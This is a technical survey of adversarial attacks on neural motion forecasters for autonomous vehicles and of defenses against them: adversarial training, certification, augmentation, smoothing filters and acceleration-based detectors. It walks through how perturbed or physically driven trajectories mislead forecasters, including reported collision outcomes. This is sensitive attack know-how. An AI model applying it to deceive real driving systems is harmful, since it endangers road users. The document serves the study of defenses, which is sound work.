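# Adversarial training and certified defenses for neural motion forecasters

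## Trajectory forecasters and attacks on their input

Trajectory forecasting, or motion forecasting, is the task of predicting where nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians will move over the next few seconds. In a self-driving car it sits between perception, which detects and tracks road users, and planning, which uses the forecasts to choose the car's own path. The leading forecasters are neural networks and, like other neural networks, their output can change greatly after a small, well-chosen change to the input. The input here is a short list of past positions, and shifting those positions by less than a metre can move the forecast by several metres. The two main remedies are adversarial training, which trains the network on such altered inputs, and certified defenses, which come with a proof that the forecast cannot move beyond some limit as long as the change to the input stays small.

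### What goes in and what comes out

Much of the work uses nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded city driving. *SHARP* (Prutsch, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that it contains about 50,000 forecasting scenarios, each with two seconds of past and six seconds of future at two positions per second. The forecaster therefore receives 4 past positions for each road user and must predict 12 future ones. Each position is a pair of coordinates in metres, so one car's history is 8 numbers and its forecast is 24. Most forecasters also use the histories of nearby road users, many use a lane map, and some use headings or speeds.

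Four positions are rarely enough to determine what happens next. A car that has approached a junction in a straight line may carry on or turn, and a network trained to give one answer under a squared-error penalty would tend to average the two and forecast a path that no driver would take. Forecasters therefore commonly return K different paths, often with a probability for each. The SHARP model holds K learned query vectors and decodes each into a path. Training corrects only the path closest to the true one, so the others can cover other manoeuvres. AgentFormer draws K random codes from a learned distribution and turns each into a path. It is one of the forecasters that Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) set out to defend in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*.

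### Measuring the error

Two numbers summarize how far a path lies from what the road user really did. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between predicted and true positions, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step. With p for predicted and s for true positions over T future steps, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DTP-Attack*, write them in essentially this form:

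$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert p_t-s_t\rVert,\qquad \text{FDE}=\lVert p_T-s_T\rVert$$

Take a toy forecast of three steps and two paths, for a car that in fact drives straight on at a steady speed.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True path | (5, 0) | (10, 0) | (15, 0) | | |
| Path A, turning left | (5, 1) | (10, 3) | (15, 8) | 4 m | 8 m |
| Path B, going straight but slower | (4, 0) | (8, 0) | (12, 0) | 2 m | 3 m |

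Suppose a forecast contains two paths, each scored at three time steps. Path A misses by 1, 3 and 8 m, so its average displacement error (ADE) is 12/3 = 4 m and its final displacement error (FDE) is 8 m. Path B misses by 1, 2 and 3 m, so its ADE is 2 m and its FDE is 3 m. Best-of-K error counts only the closest path, so the forecast's best-of-2 ADE and FDE are 2 m and 3 m. Waymo's motion prediction benchmark takes the minimum separately for each measure, so the lowest ADE and the lowest FDE may come from different paths.

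Best-of-K error is lenient because it ignores the probabilities a forecaster assigns to its paths. If the forecaster in the example had put a probability of 0.8 on path A, a planner that relied on the probabilities would have prepared for a left turn, but the best-of-2 ADE would still be 2 m. On nuScenes, the SHARP model has a best-of-5 FDE of 1.92 m, but its highest-ranked path ends 6.02 m from the true endpoint on average.

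Anyone comparing defenses has to check which of these a study reports, and even then the numbers are hard to compare across studies. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, scored only the most probable path and measured a clean ADE of 2.69 m on nuScenes for the map-based version of Trajectron++, a much-studied forecaster from 2020. Li, Yan and colleagues scored the same model in the same way and got 1.99 m. Both studies drew 100 scenarios at random, and their clean results differed by 0.7 m.

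### The attack as an optimization problem

The attacker picks one road user, the target, and looks for a change δ to its history X that makes the forecast as wrong as possible, subject to a limit ε on the size of δ, the perturbation budget. For a forecaster with K paths, the objective that Cao and colleagues start from amounts to

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \min_{k}\ \lVert \hat Y^{(k)}(X+\delta)-Y\rVert^{2}$$

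where Ŷ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th predicted path and Y the true one. The minimum over k means that the attacker has to spoil all K paths at once, since a single good survivor keeps the error low. Y remains the future that the dataset recorded after the unaltered history. This is not always a fair yardstick: Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, point out that a car on the perturbed path may be physically unable to reach that future.

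Attackers can also push the forecast in a chosen direction. Zhang and colleagues maximized its average shift to the left, right, front or rear, because a sideways shift of half a lane width (1.85 m in their data) can change a forecast from driving straight to changing lanes.

The standard search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack image classifiers and to train them. One step reads

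$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}(\nabla_{x}L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

Here L is the loss, θ the network's weights, α the step size, 𝒮 the set of allowed changes, and Π the projection to the nearest point in 𝒮. Despite the "descent" in its name, the method increases L by descending on −L.

Suppose a car is driving along the x-axis at 10 m/s, with past positions (−15, 0), (−10, 0), (−5, 0) and (0, 0), and the attacker has a budget of 0.5 m per coordinate. For brevity, this example follows only the sideways coordinates, which earlier steps have shifted by 0.1, −0.2, 0.45 and 0.4 m. The attacker runs the forecaster on the shifted history, computes the error and backpropagates it to the input with the weights held fixed. The sign of each coordinate's gradient shows whether increasing that coordinate slightly would raise or lower the error. If the signs are +, −,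 +, +, a step of 0.1 m changes the shifts to 0.2, −0.3, 0.55 and 0.5 m. The third exceeds the budget, so the projection reduces it to 0.5 m and leaves the others unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues return to the allowed set in another way, by shrinking the whole perturbation by a common factor until it meets all their constraints, some of which are physical. If the budget were the only constraint, this would give roughly 0.18, −0.27, 0.5 and 0.45. They ran up to 100 iterations. Cao and colleagues tested their models with 20, after seeing the attack level off at about that number.

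PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their images were handwritten digits and small photographs, so applying the conjecture to forecasters is an extrapolation.

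### Two measures of size

The 0.5 m in the example is a limit on the L∞ norm, the largest absolute change in any one coordinate. The L2 norm measures the total change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The example perturbation, with sideways shifts of 0.2, −0.3, 0.5 and 0.5 m and no lengthways change, has an L∞ norm of 0.5 m and an L2 norm of √0.63, about 0.79 m.

This would be bookkeeping if everyone used the same measure, but they do not. Cao and colleagues attack and train with L∞ budgets of 0.5 and 1 m. The guarantee that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved for image classifiers, on which later certificates build, holds for the L2 norm. For a history with d coordinates the two are related by

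$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\ \le\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\ \le\ \sqrt d\,\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$$

A nuScenes history has d = 8 coordinates, so an attack that moves every coordinate by 0.5 m has an L2 size of √8 × 0.5 ≈ 1.41 m. A certificate must reach that L2 radius to cover the whole L∞ budget of 0.5 m. A certified L2 radius of 0.5 m covers a 0.5 m shift in a single coordinate, but only about 0.18 m in each if all eight move at once. The gap between the L2 radius and the L∞ budget it covers grows with longer histories. Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, supplies five seconds of past positions at ten per second, which gives 100 coordinates and a factor of √100 = 10. The same 0.5 m radius then covers simultaneous shifts of only 5 cm per coordinate.

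### Where an altered history comes from

An attacker can create an adversarial trajectory by physically driving it. Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who controls a vehicle near the self-driving car, computes a path in advance and has software steer the vehicle along it. The self-driving car's sensors and tracker work perfectly; the perturbation is the difference between the path the attacker's vehicle took and the one it would have taken in normal driving. In one of their examples, shifting positions by at most 0.5 m over three seconds raised the forecast's average leftward deviation from 0.18 to 1.27 m. The planning logic of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, would have responded to the falsely predicted lane change by braking at 12 m/s², which exceeds its own limit for normal driving.

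An attacker cannot know in advance how the surrounding traffic will move, but when Zhang and colleagues used forecasts of that movement instead, the attack kept 95% of its effect. The attack is less effective when it must mislead several forecasts in a row. On the Apolloscape dataset, it raised average displacement error (ADE) by 239% when it targeted a single forecast and by 142% when it targeted every forecast over three seconds.

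Perception errors can also corrupt a forecaster's input history by misplacing a road user or confusing it with another. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on object detectors and trackers, including one that perturbs only a few frames and causes a long-lasting tracking failure. Trackers can lose or swap road users even without an attack. A tracking error can put a car where no car could have driven, whereas a path that was actually driven must respect the vehicle's physical limits, so a defense designed for one kind of alteration may miss the other.

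The damage varies widely. Zhang and colleagues perturbed each position by up to 1 m and raised ADE by 167% on average across ten combinations of forecaster and dataset, using models from 2022 or earlier. More recently, Schumann and colleagues attacked Trajectron++ with a limit of 0.25 m. Its ADE rose from 0.12 to 4.99 m on recorded roundabout traffic, but only from 0.47 to 0.66 m on left turns from a driving simulator. On the same roundabouts, the ADE of ADAPT, a forecaster from 2023, rose only from 0.54 to 0.66 m. Trajectron++ had been much more accurate than ADAPT there before the attack, so a forecaster's error on clean data does not reliably predict its error under attack.

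### What the attacker knows

PGD needs white-box access to the model, meaning its architecture, weights and gradients. Most studies of defenses assume the attacker has this access, but attacks with less access seem to work nearly as well. Zhang and colleagues also tried a black-box search that uses only the model's forecasts, and it raised errors about as much as PGD did. They attribute this to the small search space, a handful of positions on a plane. Perturbations that they computed against one model raised the error of a different model in 90% of cases.

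Li, Yan and colleagues went further and used only a yes-or-no answer about whether the attack had pushed the error over a threshold. With 1,000 queries per scenario, they multiplied ADE by 1.9 to 4.2. Computing that answer requires both the forecast and the true future, so the attack depends on more information than the answer alone. Keeping the weights secret is therefore a weak defense. In a serious test, the attacker also knows which defense is in place.

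### Training against the attack, and proving a limit

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The objective is to find the weights θ that minimize the average loss when each training example x, with correct answer y, is given the worst allowed perturbation. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training. For a forecaster, x is the input history and y is the true future path. Each training step runs a few PGD steps against the current weights, then updates the weights on the perturbed histories. The next step computes new perturbations because the updated weights are vulnerable to different ones. Many multi-path forecasters sample randomly, which makes the gradients that PGD follows noisier and this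 training less effective.

If the inner maximum were small for every possible history, no allowed perturbation could do much harm. But PGD gives only a lower bound on that maximum, because there may be a worse perturbation than the one it finds. Cohen and colleagues distinguish empirical from certified defenses on this basis. An empirical defense, such as adversarial training, has withstood the attacks tried on it, but stronger attacks later broke many such defenses. A certified defense comes with a proof that covers every perturbation in a stated set.

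A certificate for an image classifier proves that the label stays the same when the input is perturbed. A forecast is a list of coordinates that will nearly always shift a little, so a certificate for a forecaster has to bound the shift instead. *TrajRS* (2026), which develops such a certificate for pedestrian forecasts, describes the aim as keeping the prediction close to the correct future under any disturbance within the certified range. Certificates that scale to large networks are conservative, so they can fail to cover harmless perturbations. The true worst-case error of a certified model therefore lies between the largest error that an attack has achieved and the largest that the certificate permits, and the gap can be wide.

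## Choosing which perturbations to defend against

Adversarial training and certification both require the designer to choose a set 𝒮 of allowed changes. The simplest choice is a norm ball, which contains every change whose norm is at most the budget ε. This is often good enough for images, since a faintly altered photograph is still a possible photograph. But a slightly altered path may be impossible for a car to drive, depending heavily on how often the dataset samples positions.

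### Half a metre at two sampling rates

Any three successive positions in the input history imply an acceleration:

$$a_t=\frac{p_{t+1}-2p_t+p_{t-1}}{\Delta t^{2}}$$

Moving the middle of three consecutive positions by δ changes the implied acceleration by 2δ/Δt². At the 2 Hz of nuScenes, Δt is 0.5 s, so a 0.5 m shift changes the acceleration by 1/0.25 = 4 m/s², about the same as firm braking. At the 10 Hz of Argoverse 2, the same shift changes it by 1/0.01 = 100 m/s², about ten times the acceleration of gravity. Keeping the change to 4 m/s² at 10 Hz would limit the shift to 2 cm.

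A 0.5 m ball at 10 Hz contains drivable paths, such as one that drifts gradually to the side, but PGD does not favour them. Li and colleagues argue that hand-set physical limits capture real vehicle dynamics poorly, so their attack constrains only the distance from the original path, which they expect to be enough to preserve feasibility. That assumption is reasonable for small shifts at 2 Hz but poor at 10 Hz.

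### Limits taken from the data

Zhang and colleagues cap the shift of each position at 1 m by default. Lanes in their data are about 3.7 m wide and cars about 1.7 m, so a car in the middle of its lane can move 1 m sideways without leaving it. They also require the altered path's speed, its acceleration along and across the direction of travel, and the rate at which each acceleration changes (the jerk) to stay within three standard deviations of their means.

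When a gradient step breaks one of these limits, the factor λ by which the attack shrinks the perturbation Δ is the largest that repairs it:

$$\max\ \lambda\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(H+\lambda\Delta),\quad 0\le\lambda\le 1$$

Here H is the recorded history, and C holds when a path meets every constraint. Suppose a car is driving straight ahead, its position is sampled at 2 Hz, and Δ moves one position 0.5 m to the side. The sideways acceleration is then 2, −4 and 2 m/s² at successive steps, and the jerk reaches 12 m/s³. The nuScenes limits are 0.94 m/s² and 1.07 m/s³. The acceleration limit alone would allow a scaling factor λ of 0.23, but the jerk limit reduces it to 0.09, which leaves a shift of about 4.5 cm. Under the looser Apolloscape limits, the shift would be 13 cm. Because λ scales the whole perturbation, one jagged point shrinks it everywhere, even where it violated no limit,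 so the search can stop well short of the worst path that the limits allow.

Even so, this attack raised ADE by 167% on average. With the cap cut from 1 m to 0.2 m, it still raised ADE on Apolloscape by 86%, a little over a third of the rise at 1 m.

Limits of this kind depend on the dataset they come from. The ceiling on forward acceleration is 9.9 m/s² for Apolloscape, 2.6 for nuScenes and 1.5 for the highway recordings of NGSIM. In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) object that dataset statistics are too coarse to keep paths realistic. They cite accelerations above 20 m/s² in nuScenes, twice what a top sports car manages, but Zhang and colleagues' limit for nuScenes is far lower. The objection does hold for steering, because none of the limits bounds curvature directly. At 1 m/s, a sideways acceleration of 0.94 m/s² permits a turn with a radius of about 1 m, which no ordinary car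 can make. When Cao and colleagues ran the attack on nuScenes, 9 to 14% of its paths broke their curvature limit.

### Perturbing through a vehicle model

AdvDO, short for adversarial dynamic optimization, changes how the car drives and lets the positions follow. It relies on a kinematic bicycle model, a simple description of a steered vehicle with two control inputs at each step: the acceleration a and the curvature κ of the path. From speed v, heading φ and position (x, y), the next state is

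$$v_{t+1}=v_t+a_t\Delta t,\quad \varphi_{t+1}=\varphi_t+v_t\kappa_t\Delta t,\quad x_{t+1}=x_t+v_t\cos\varphi_t\,\Delta t,\quad y_{t+1}=y_t+v_t\sin\varphi_t\,\Delta t$$

All of this is differentiable, so backpropagation can carry the gradient of the forecast error through the positions to the controls.

Four positions at 2 Hz are too sparse to infer the controls directly. AdvDO first interpolates between them, then adjusts the controls until the model's path passes through the recorded positions with realistic speed, acceleration and curvature. It then runs 30 steps of PGD on the controls, within hard limits. The loss combines the forecast error with penalties for coming close to other road users, for leaving the realistic range and for straying from the original path, with a tolerance of 1 m. The last penalty is soft, so the path can still deviate by more than 1 m.

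The attack raised ADE by 70 to 85% on four forecasters, which were AgentFormer and Trajectron++, each with and without a map. The ADE of AgentFormer with a map rose from 1.83 to 3.39 m. Zhang and colleagues' attack raised the error of the same four forecasters by 21 to 35%. After Cao and colleagues replaced that attack's limits with those of real vehicles, it raised the error by at most about 3%.

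Realistic perturbations can do far more damage than that last figure suggests, as AdvDO did while also keeping to vehicle limits. The difference probably comes from how the attacks search. Shrinking a jagged perturbation until it becomes drivable leaves very little of it, whereas a search over controls considers only drivable paths from the start. Larger detours do not seem to be the reason. In the *Supplementary Material* to AdvDO, Cao, Xiao and colleagues compared both attacks' paths with the originals on five similarity measures, and AdvDO's paths were closer on all five. Five licensed drivers looked at 50 of AdvDO's paths and judged that 2.2 on average broke traffic rules. In simulations where the self-driving car replanned every half-second, the attack led to collisions in 12 of 150 scenes with one planner and 7 of 150 with another.

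### When the recorded future becomes the wrong answer

The recorded future, an unfair yardstick when a car on the altered path could not reach it, is also the target in adversarial training.

A car is travelling at 10 m/s, and its last two recorded positions, half a second apart, are (−5, 0) and (0, 0). It then brakes at 8 m/s² and stops after 6.25 m. An attack with a budget of 0.5 m can move the two positions to (−5.5, 0) and (0.5, 0). The car now appears to be travelling at 12 m/s, 5.75 m from the recorded stopping point. To stop there, it would have to brake at 12²/(2 × 5.75) ≈ 12.5 m/s², but tyres on a dry road allow only about 10 m/s². A forecast that the car will overshoot is correct for the perturbed input but counts as an error when measured against the recorded stop, so adversarial training would push the network towards forecasting impossible stops.

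Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, describe the same problem at a junction. An attacker plans to turn left and wants the self-driving car to expect otherwise, but the altered approach to the junction makes the turn impossible. The forecast of "no left turn" is then correct, so the attack has not deceived the car. Zhang and colleagues guard against this only partly, because their physical check includes only three recorded positions after the altered stretch, which at 2 Hz reaches 1.5 s into the future.

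AdvDO's two variants roughly show how much this choice matters. The main variant fixes the car's state at the start of the history and lets its present state change. The other fixes the present state, so the recorded future remains as drivable as before. With a map, AgentFormer's ADE rose by 85% under the main variant and by 22% with the present state fixed, while Trajectron++'s rose by 70% and 32%. Bad labels may not explain the whole difference, because forecasters also rely most on the present state. Still, part of each larger increase probably comes from forecasts that were reasonable for the altered car.

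The correct target also depends on how the history was altered. If an attacker drove the car in the example that way, it really is doing 12 m/s. If the attacker fooled the perception system instead, the car is still doing 10 m/s, and the recorded future is the correct target however absurd the history looks. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) demonstrates the second kind of attack on a real test car. The attack targets perception by LiDAR, a laser scanner, and concentrates on a single point in the scene.

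### The future-state attack

For driven attacks, Schumann and colleagues perturb both the past and the future. They recover the controls behind the recorded motion in each, then run PGD on both control sequences. Each acceleration may change by at most 2 m/s² and each curvature by at most 0.05 per metre. The resulting curvature may not exceed 0.2 per metre (a minimum turning radius of 5 m), and the resulting acceleration must stay within the dataset's range. The forecaster receives only the altered past. They include the altered future to show that a drivable continuation exists near the recorded one.

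The loss includes a barrier term, −ln(0.9 − d), which keeps the paths close to the originals by growing without limit as the deviation d approaches 0.9 m. If a step would take d past 0.9 m, the attack halves the step until it no longer does. For the past, d is the distance between the altered and recorded positions at the same moment. For the future, d is the distance to the recorded path as a whole, so the car has to follow the same route but may run early or late. The manoeuvre therefore stays reachable, but not necessarily with its exact timing, although the error still compares the forecast with the recorded position at each moment.

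The test used 1,024 left turns from a driving simulator, sampled at 10 Hz, with Trajectron++ forecasting 1.2 seconds ahead. Every attack in the table was designed to maximize ADE under the same 0.9 m cap. The third attack is Schumann and colleagues' own control, which is similar but not identical to AdvDO.

| What the attack perturbs | ADE | Largest shift in the history (average) | Acceleration in the history (average) |
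|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 m | – | 0.5 m/s² |
| Positions, with no limit on motion | 4.05 m | 0.77 m | 53 m/s² |
| Positions, with Zhang and colleagues' limits | 3.07 m | 0.71 m | 49 m/s² |
| Controls of the past | 1.03 m | 0.84 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Controls of past and future | 0.25 m | 0.15 m | 0.9 m/s² |

The plain position attack multiplied ADE by 35, using histories in which the car accelerates at more than five times gravity. Adding limits computed from the data hardly helped. Schumann and colleagues attribute this mainly to the use of absolute bounds. Their simulator data also include several collisions, whose extreme values loosen any bound computed from the data. The attack on past controls moved the car further than either position attack but caused only a quarter to a third as much error, so jaggedness in the history seems to have increased the forecaster's error more than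 distance did.

The last row probably understates the error its limits permit. When Schumann and colleagues kept the same limits but had the attack maximize FDE, ADE reached 0.58 m. An attack that maximizes ADE should have reached at least that value, so some of the drop from 1.03 to 0.25 m is due to the search stopping too early.

Later results agree. Schumann and colleagues used the future-state attack in their roundabout test of Trajectron++, whose ADE reached 6.3 m when they raised the cap to 1 m. *STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) applied the same attack to newer forecasters, also on roundabouts. With the same cap, best-of-6 ADE rose from 1.74 to 2.32 m for ADAPT, from 1.36 to 10.2 m for Wayformer, and from 1.65 to 14.5 m for AutoBot.

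AutoBot's error stayed between 14.47 and 14.49 m whether the perturbation was capped at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 m, and whichever of three forecasters the attack had targeted. Schumann and colleagues infer that an attacker would not need access to the specific model. But because the error did not grow with the cap, it could also come from something that all the altered histories share, such as the smoothing that the vehicle model introduces. Running the same procedure with a cap of zero would separate the two explanations.

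No set of altered histories covers one of the attacks in the 2025 study. This attack searches for a future in which the attacker's car hits the self-driving car while the forecast stays unchanged. With perturbed controls, 72% of the resulting paths ended in a collision, although the largest shift in the history averaged only 7 cm and ADE was 0.12 m, about the clean level. Adversarial training on histories can do little about this, because the forecaster received a nearly ordinary left turn and predicted one, and the attacker's car then departed from that prediction.

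### What adversarial training on AdvDO gained

Zhang and colleagues declined to use adversarial training, citing its cost and its poor carry-over between attack goals, and turned to augmentation, filtering and detection instead. Cao and colleagues did try it. They trained AgentFormer with a map once against Zhang and colleagues' attack and once against the main variant of AdvDO, and Cao and colleagues give the full results in the supplement:

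| Training | Clean ADE | ADE under Zhang and colleagues' attack | ADE under AdvDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.83 m | 2.34 m | 3.39 m |
| Against Zhang and colleagues' attack | 2.69 m | 2.72 m | 2.81 m |
| Against AdvDO | 2.38 m | 2.42 m | 2.54 m |

Training against AdvDO lowered the error under AdvDO by 25% and raised the clean error by 30%. The paper's headline figure, a 54% gain in robustness, matches the 0.85 m reduction in error under attack divided by the 1.56 m that AdvDO added to the ordinary model's error. Training against Zhang and colleagues' attack raised the clean error by 47% and lowered the error under AdvDO by only 17%.

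Cao and colleagues conclude that realistic perturbations are essential to successful adversarial training, and the table supports this for this one forecaster on nuScenes. But under Zhang and colleagues' attack (middle column), both defended models did worse than the undefended one, including the model trained on that attack. Adversarial training made error rise less under attack, but it raised the error on clean inputs so much that the defended models were more accurate than the undefended one only under the stronger attack.

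Training on drivable alterations does not have to reduce accuracy. When Cao and colleagues used the vehicle model to push paths forward, backward, left or right and added the results to the training data, clean ADE fell from 1.83 to 1.69 m. The loss of accuracy seems to come from training on the worst alteration each time, and recorded futures that no longer fit the altered paths may add to it.

### A loose set or a tight one

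A loose perturbation set gives a stronger guarantee than a tight one, because a forecaster that withstood everything in a 1 m ball would also withstand every drivable path inside it. A ball requires no assumptions about vehicle dynamics, so it also suits pedestrians, whose motion a bicycle model does not describe. It also covers the false positions that a faulty or attacked perception system can produce, and it is the shape of the region that randomized smoothing certifies.

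Adversarial training leaves a forecaster vulnerable to many perturbations, though. Each PGD run yields one perturbation, which will usually be jagged if the perturbation set is loose and the sampling rate is high. The network then loses accuracy by learning to handle histories that no car can produce, and it may see few of the smooth ones that an attacker could drive. For attacks by a driver, this is a reason to limit the controls and check that the recorded future remains reachable. Perception errors are better modeled by a norm ball around the recorded history, with the original future as the target, provided that the radius reflects the errors of the tracker in use at its actual sampling rate.

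Schumann and colleagues add that simple filters on acceleration and steering could detect the impossible histories, so a forecaster would not need to withstand them. But the self-driving car would still need a forecast for any road user whose history it rejected.

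## Augmentation, filtering and detection of anomalous histories

Adversarial training has to run an attack at every training step. Several other defenses need less computation because they skip this step, and many of them build on Zhang and colleagues' observation that the altered histories keep changing acceleration, which ordinary drivers rarely do. A designer can add such jagged paths to the training data, smooth them before the forecaster receives them, or flag them as suspicious. Zhang and colleagues tested all three approaches on Apolloscape with three forecasters from 2019 and 2020 (GRIP++, FQA and Trajectron++), and two other groups have since retested the defenses.

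### Random perturbations in the training data

Augmentation is the easiest to try. During training, Zhang and colleagues added random perturbations to a randomly chosen half of the paths, within the same limits as their attack. They also doubled the maximum number of training iterations. The method worked best on Trajectron++, whose error under attack fell by 24%. They think the extra variety reduced overfitting, since Trajectron++ is a complicated network for such low-dimensional data.

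Random noise is a poor stand-in for an attack, though, and a rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose the error responds linearly and equally to each of d coordinates, with sensitivity g, and the only limit is a budget of ε per coordinate. An attacker chooses the sign of every shift, so the error rises by dεg. Random shifts, spread evenly between −ε and ε, partly cancel each other, and their typical effect is only εg√(d/3). The attack is stronger by a factor of

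$$\frac{d\,\varepsilon g}{\varepsilon g\sqrt{d/3}}=\sqrt{3d}$$

An Apolloscape history has 6 positions, or 12 coordinates, so the factor is 6. For a history of 20 positions, it is about 11. Training on random perturbations will therefore hardly ever include an input as harmful as the ones an attacker would pick.

### What a moving average removes

Zhang and colleagues' filter replaces each position with the mean of itself and its two neighbours. In terms of the implied acceleration a, this is

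$$p'_t=\tfrac13\,(p_{t-1}+p_t+p_{t+1})=p_t+\tfrac13\,a_t\,\Delta t^{2}$$

so the filter moves a position only where the path accelerates. A sideways wobble of 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 m shrinks to a third of its size, about 0.17 m. A steady drift of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 m involves no acceleration and passes through intact.

Most perturbations lie somewhere in between. If a car sways from side to side and repeats the motion every n time steps, a three-point average keeps a fraction (1 + 2 cos(2π/n))/3 of the sway. At 2 Hz, the sampling rate of Apolloscape and nuScenes, a sway that repeats every three seconds takes 6 steps, and the filter keeps two thirds of it. At Argoverse's 10 Hz, the same sway takes 30 steps, and the filter keeps 99%. The filter is therefore fairly strong on Apolloscape and nuScenes, but very weak on Argoverse unless the perturbation changes sharply from one position to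 the next.

Real manoeuvres involve acceleration too, so the filter distorts them. When a car brakes at 4 m/s², each filtered position is off by 33 cm at 2 Hz and by 1.3 cm at 10 Hz. The newest position has no successor to average with. If the designer leaves it unfiltered, the attacker can freely alter a position that forecasters rely on heavily. If the designer averages it with only its predecessor, a car travelling at 10 m/s appears 2.5 m behind its true position at 2 Hz.

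A forecaster can adapt to these distortions if its training data go through the same filter. Without retraining, filtering every history cut the error under attack by 13% but raised the error on clean histories by 28%. Filtering in training as well, together with augmentation, cut the error under attack by 26% (28% in the paper's introduction) and raised the error on clean histories by 11%. In the example where an attack faked a lane change, this combination reduced the false leftward deviation from 1.27 to 0.91 m, and the self-driving car would have braked at 6 m/s² instead of 12.

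### An attacker who knows the filter

Zhang and colleagues write that it does not matter whether the attacker knows the filter's gradients, because the filter works through the physical properties of the path. Some defenses of image classifiers had worked only by making gradients useless to the attacker, and they failed once attackers found a way around that. A moving average is differentiable, so PGD can optimize through it, and Zhang and colleagues already assume an attacker who does this in their results.

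On that narrow point they are right, but the attacker still gains from knowing the filter. An attacker who ignores it wastes budget on wobbles that it will shrink, while one who includes it in the gradient computation will tend towards shifts that survive. Suppose a car drifts sideways with a constant acceleration of 0.5 m/s². After two seconds it is 1 m off its original path, which uses up the whole default budget, and at 2 Hz the filter moves each position by only about 4 cm. (A forecaster that takes this for the start of a lane change is making an understandable mistake, since the car really is moving sideways at 1 m/s by then.)

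Augmentation and filtering did not help in one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, because the altered path was already smooth. A car moved into the self-driving car's lane along a path that made the forecaster predict it would go straight on, and the self-driving car detected the lane change 2.5 seconds late. In another case, a car ahead varied its speed so that the forecaster predicted it would brake, and the filter worked. Zhang and colleagues give no results for an attacker unaware of the filter, so it is unknown how much an attacker gains by knowing about it.

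### Flagging histories by their acceleration

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors so that ordinary histories could skip the filter and avoid its harmful effects. One is a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that fits a boundary between two classes. It takes the size and direction of the acceleration as inputs. The other is a rule that flags a history when the variance of its acceleration exceeds a threshold. They tuned both on normal and randomly perturbed histories.

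The simple rule did better. It flagged 88% of attacked histories, but also 27% of normal ones. Filtering only the flagged histories cut the error on attacked histories by 12% and raised the error on normal ones by 6%.

Those two results are close to what the detection rates alone would predict. Filtering every history cut the attacked error by 13% and raised the clean error by 28%. Multiplying these changes by the detection rates of 88% and 27%, respectively, gives a cut of about 11% and a rise of about 8%. The detector therefore adds no robustness beyond the filter's, and mainly helps by leaving most ordinary histories unfiltered, which avoids the error that filtering would add.

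Like the filter, a threshold on variance can miss smooth perturbations. The car drifting sideways at a constant 0.5 m/s² has an acceleration variance of zero. *SA-Attack* (2024) is designed to produce smooth paths, with constraints on their curvature, on both nuScenes and Apolloscape. A rule that easily catches the 53 m/s² of the plain position attack on Trajectron++ could well miss the 1.7 m/s² of the attack on past controls.

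### Retests on other forecasters

Cao and colleagues retested these defenses on nuScenes with AgentFormer, a forecaster from 2021. The table shows their best-of-5 ADE results under a 1 m attack beside the average changes that Zhang and colleagues found on Apolloscape.

| Defense | Attacked error, Zhang and colleagues | Clean error, Zhang and colleagues | Attacked ADE, AgentFormer | Clean ADE, AgentFormer |
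|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 8.57 m | 1.86 m |
| Augmentation | – | – | 7.22 m (−16%) | 2.08 m (+12%) |
| Filtering in training and use | – | – | 6.79 m (−21%) | 2.13 m (+15%) |
| Augmentation and filtering in both | −26% | +11% | 6.62 m (−23%) | 2.13 m (+15%) |
| Filtering in use only | −13% | +28% | 7.44 m (−13%) | 2.41 m (+30%) |
| Filtering of flagged histories only | −12% | +6% | 7.59 m (−11%) | 2.03 m (+9%) |

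The agreement is striking because the dataset, forecaster and error measure all differ. It means that Zhang and colleagues' modest gains were not specific to their setup. Even with the best of these defenses, AgentFormer's error under attack is 6.62 m, more than three times its clean error. However, Cao and colleagues describe the augmentation as using adversarial examples, so it may not have been random.

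The ranking does not hold for every forecaster. On a smaller version of AgentFormer, filtering only during use was the best of the five, cutting the attacked error from 11.53 to 8.50 m, but it raised the clean error by half. On Social-GAN, a forecaster from 2018, the attacked error fell from 20.15 m to between 16.14 and 17.42 m. Cao and colleagues also connected AgentFormer to a planner, and in one scene they illustrate, the car still crashed despite augmentation and filtering.

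Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, ran a second retest, on a forecaster built around LaneGCN, a 2020 network that encodes the lane map as a graph. They included both heuristic and data-driven augmentation. Heuristic augmentation adds random perturbations of up to 1 m. Data-driven augmentation uses a network to compress each history into a short vector, adds Gaussian noise to the vector, and reconstructs a new history that resembles the old one.

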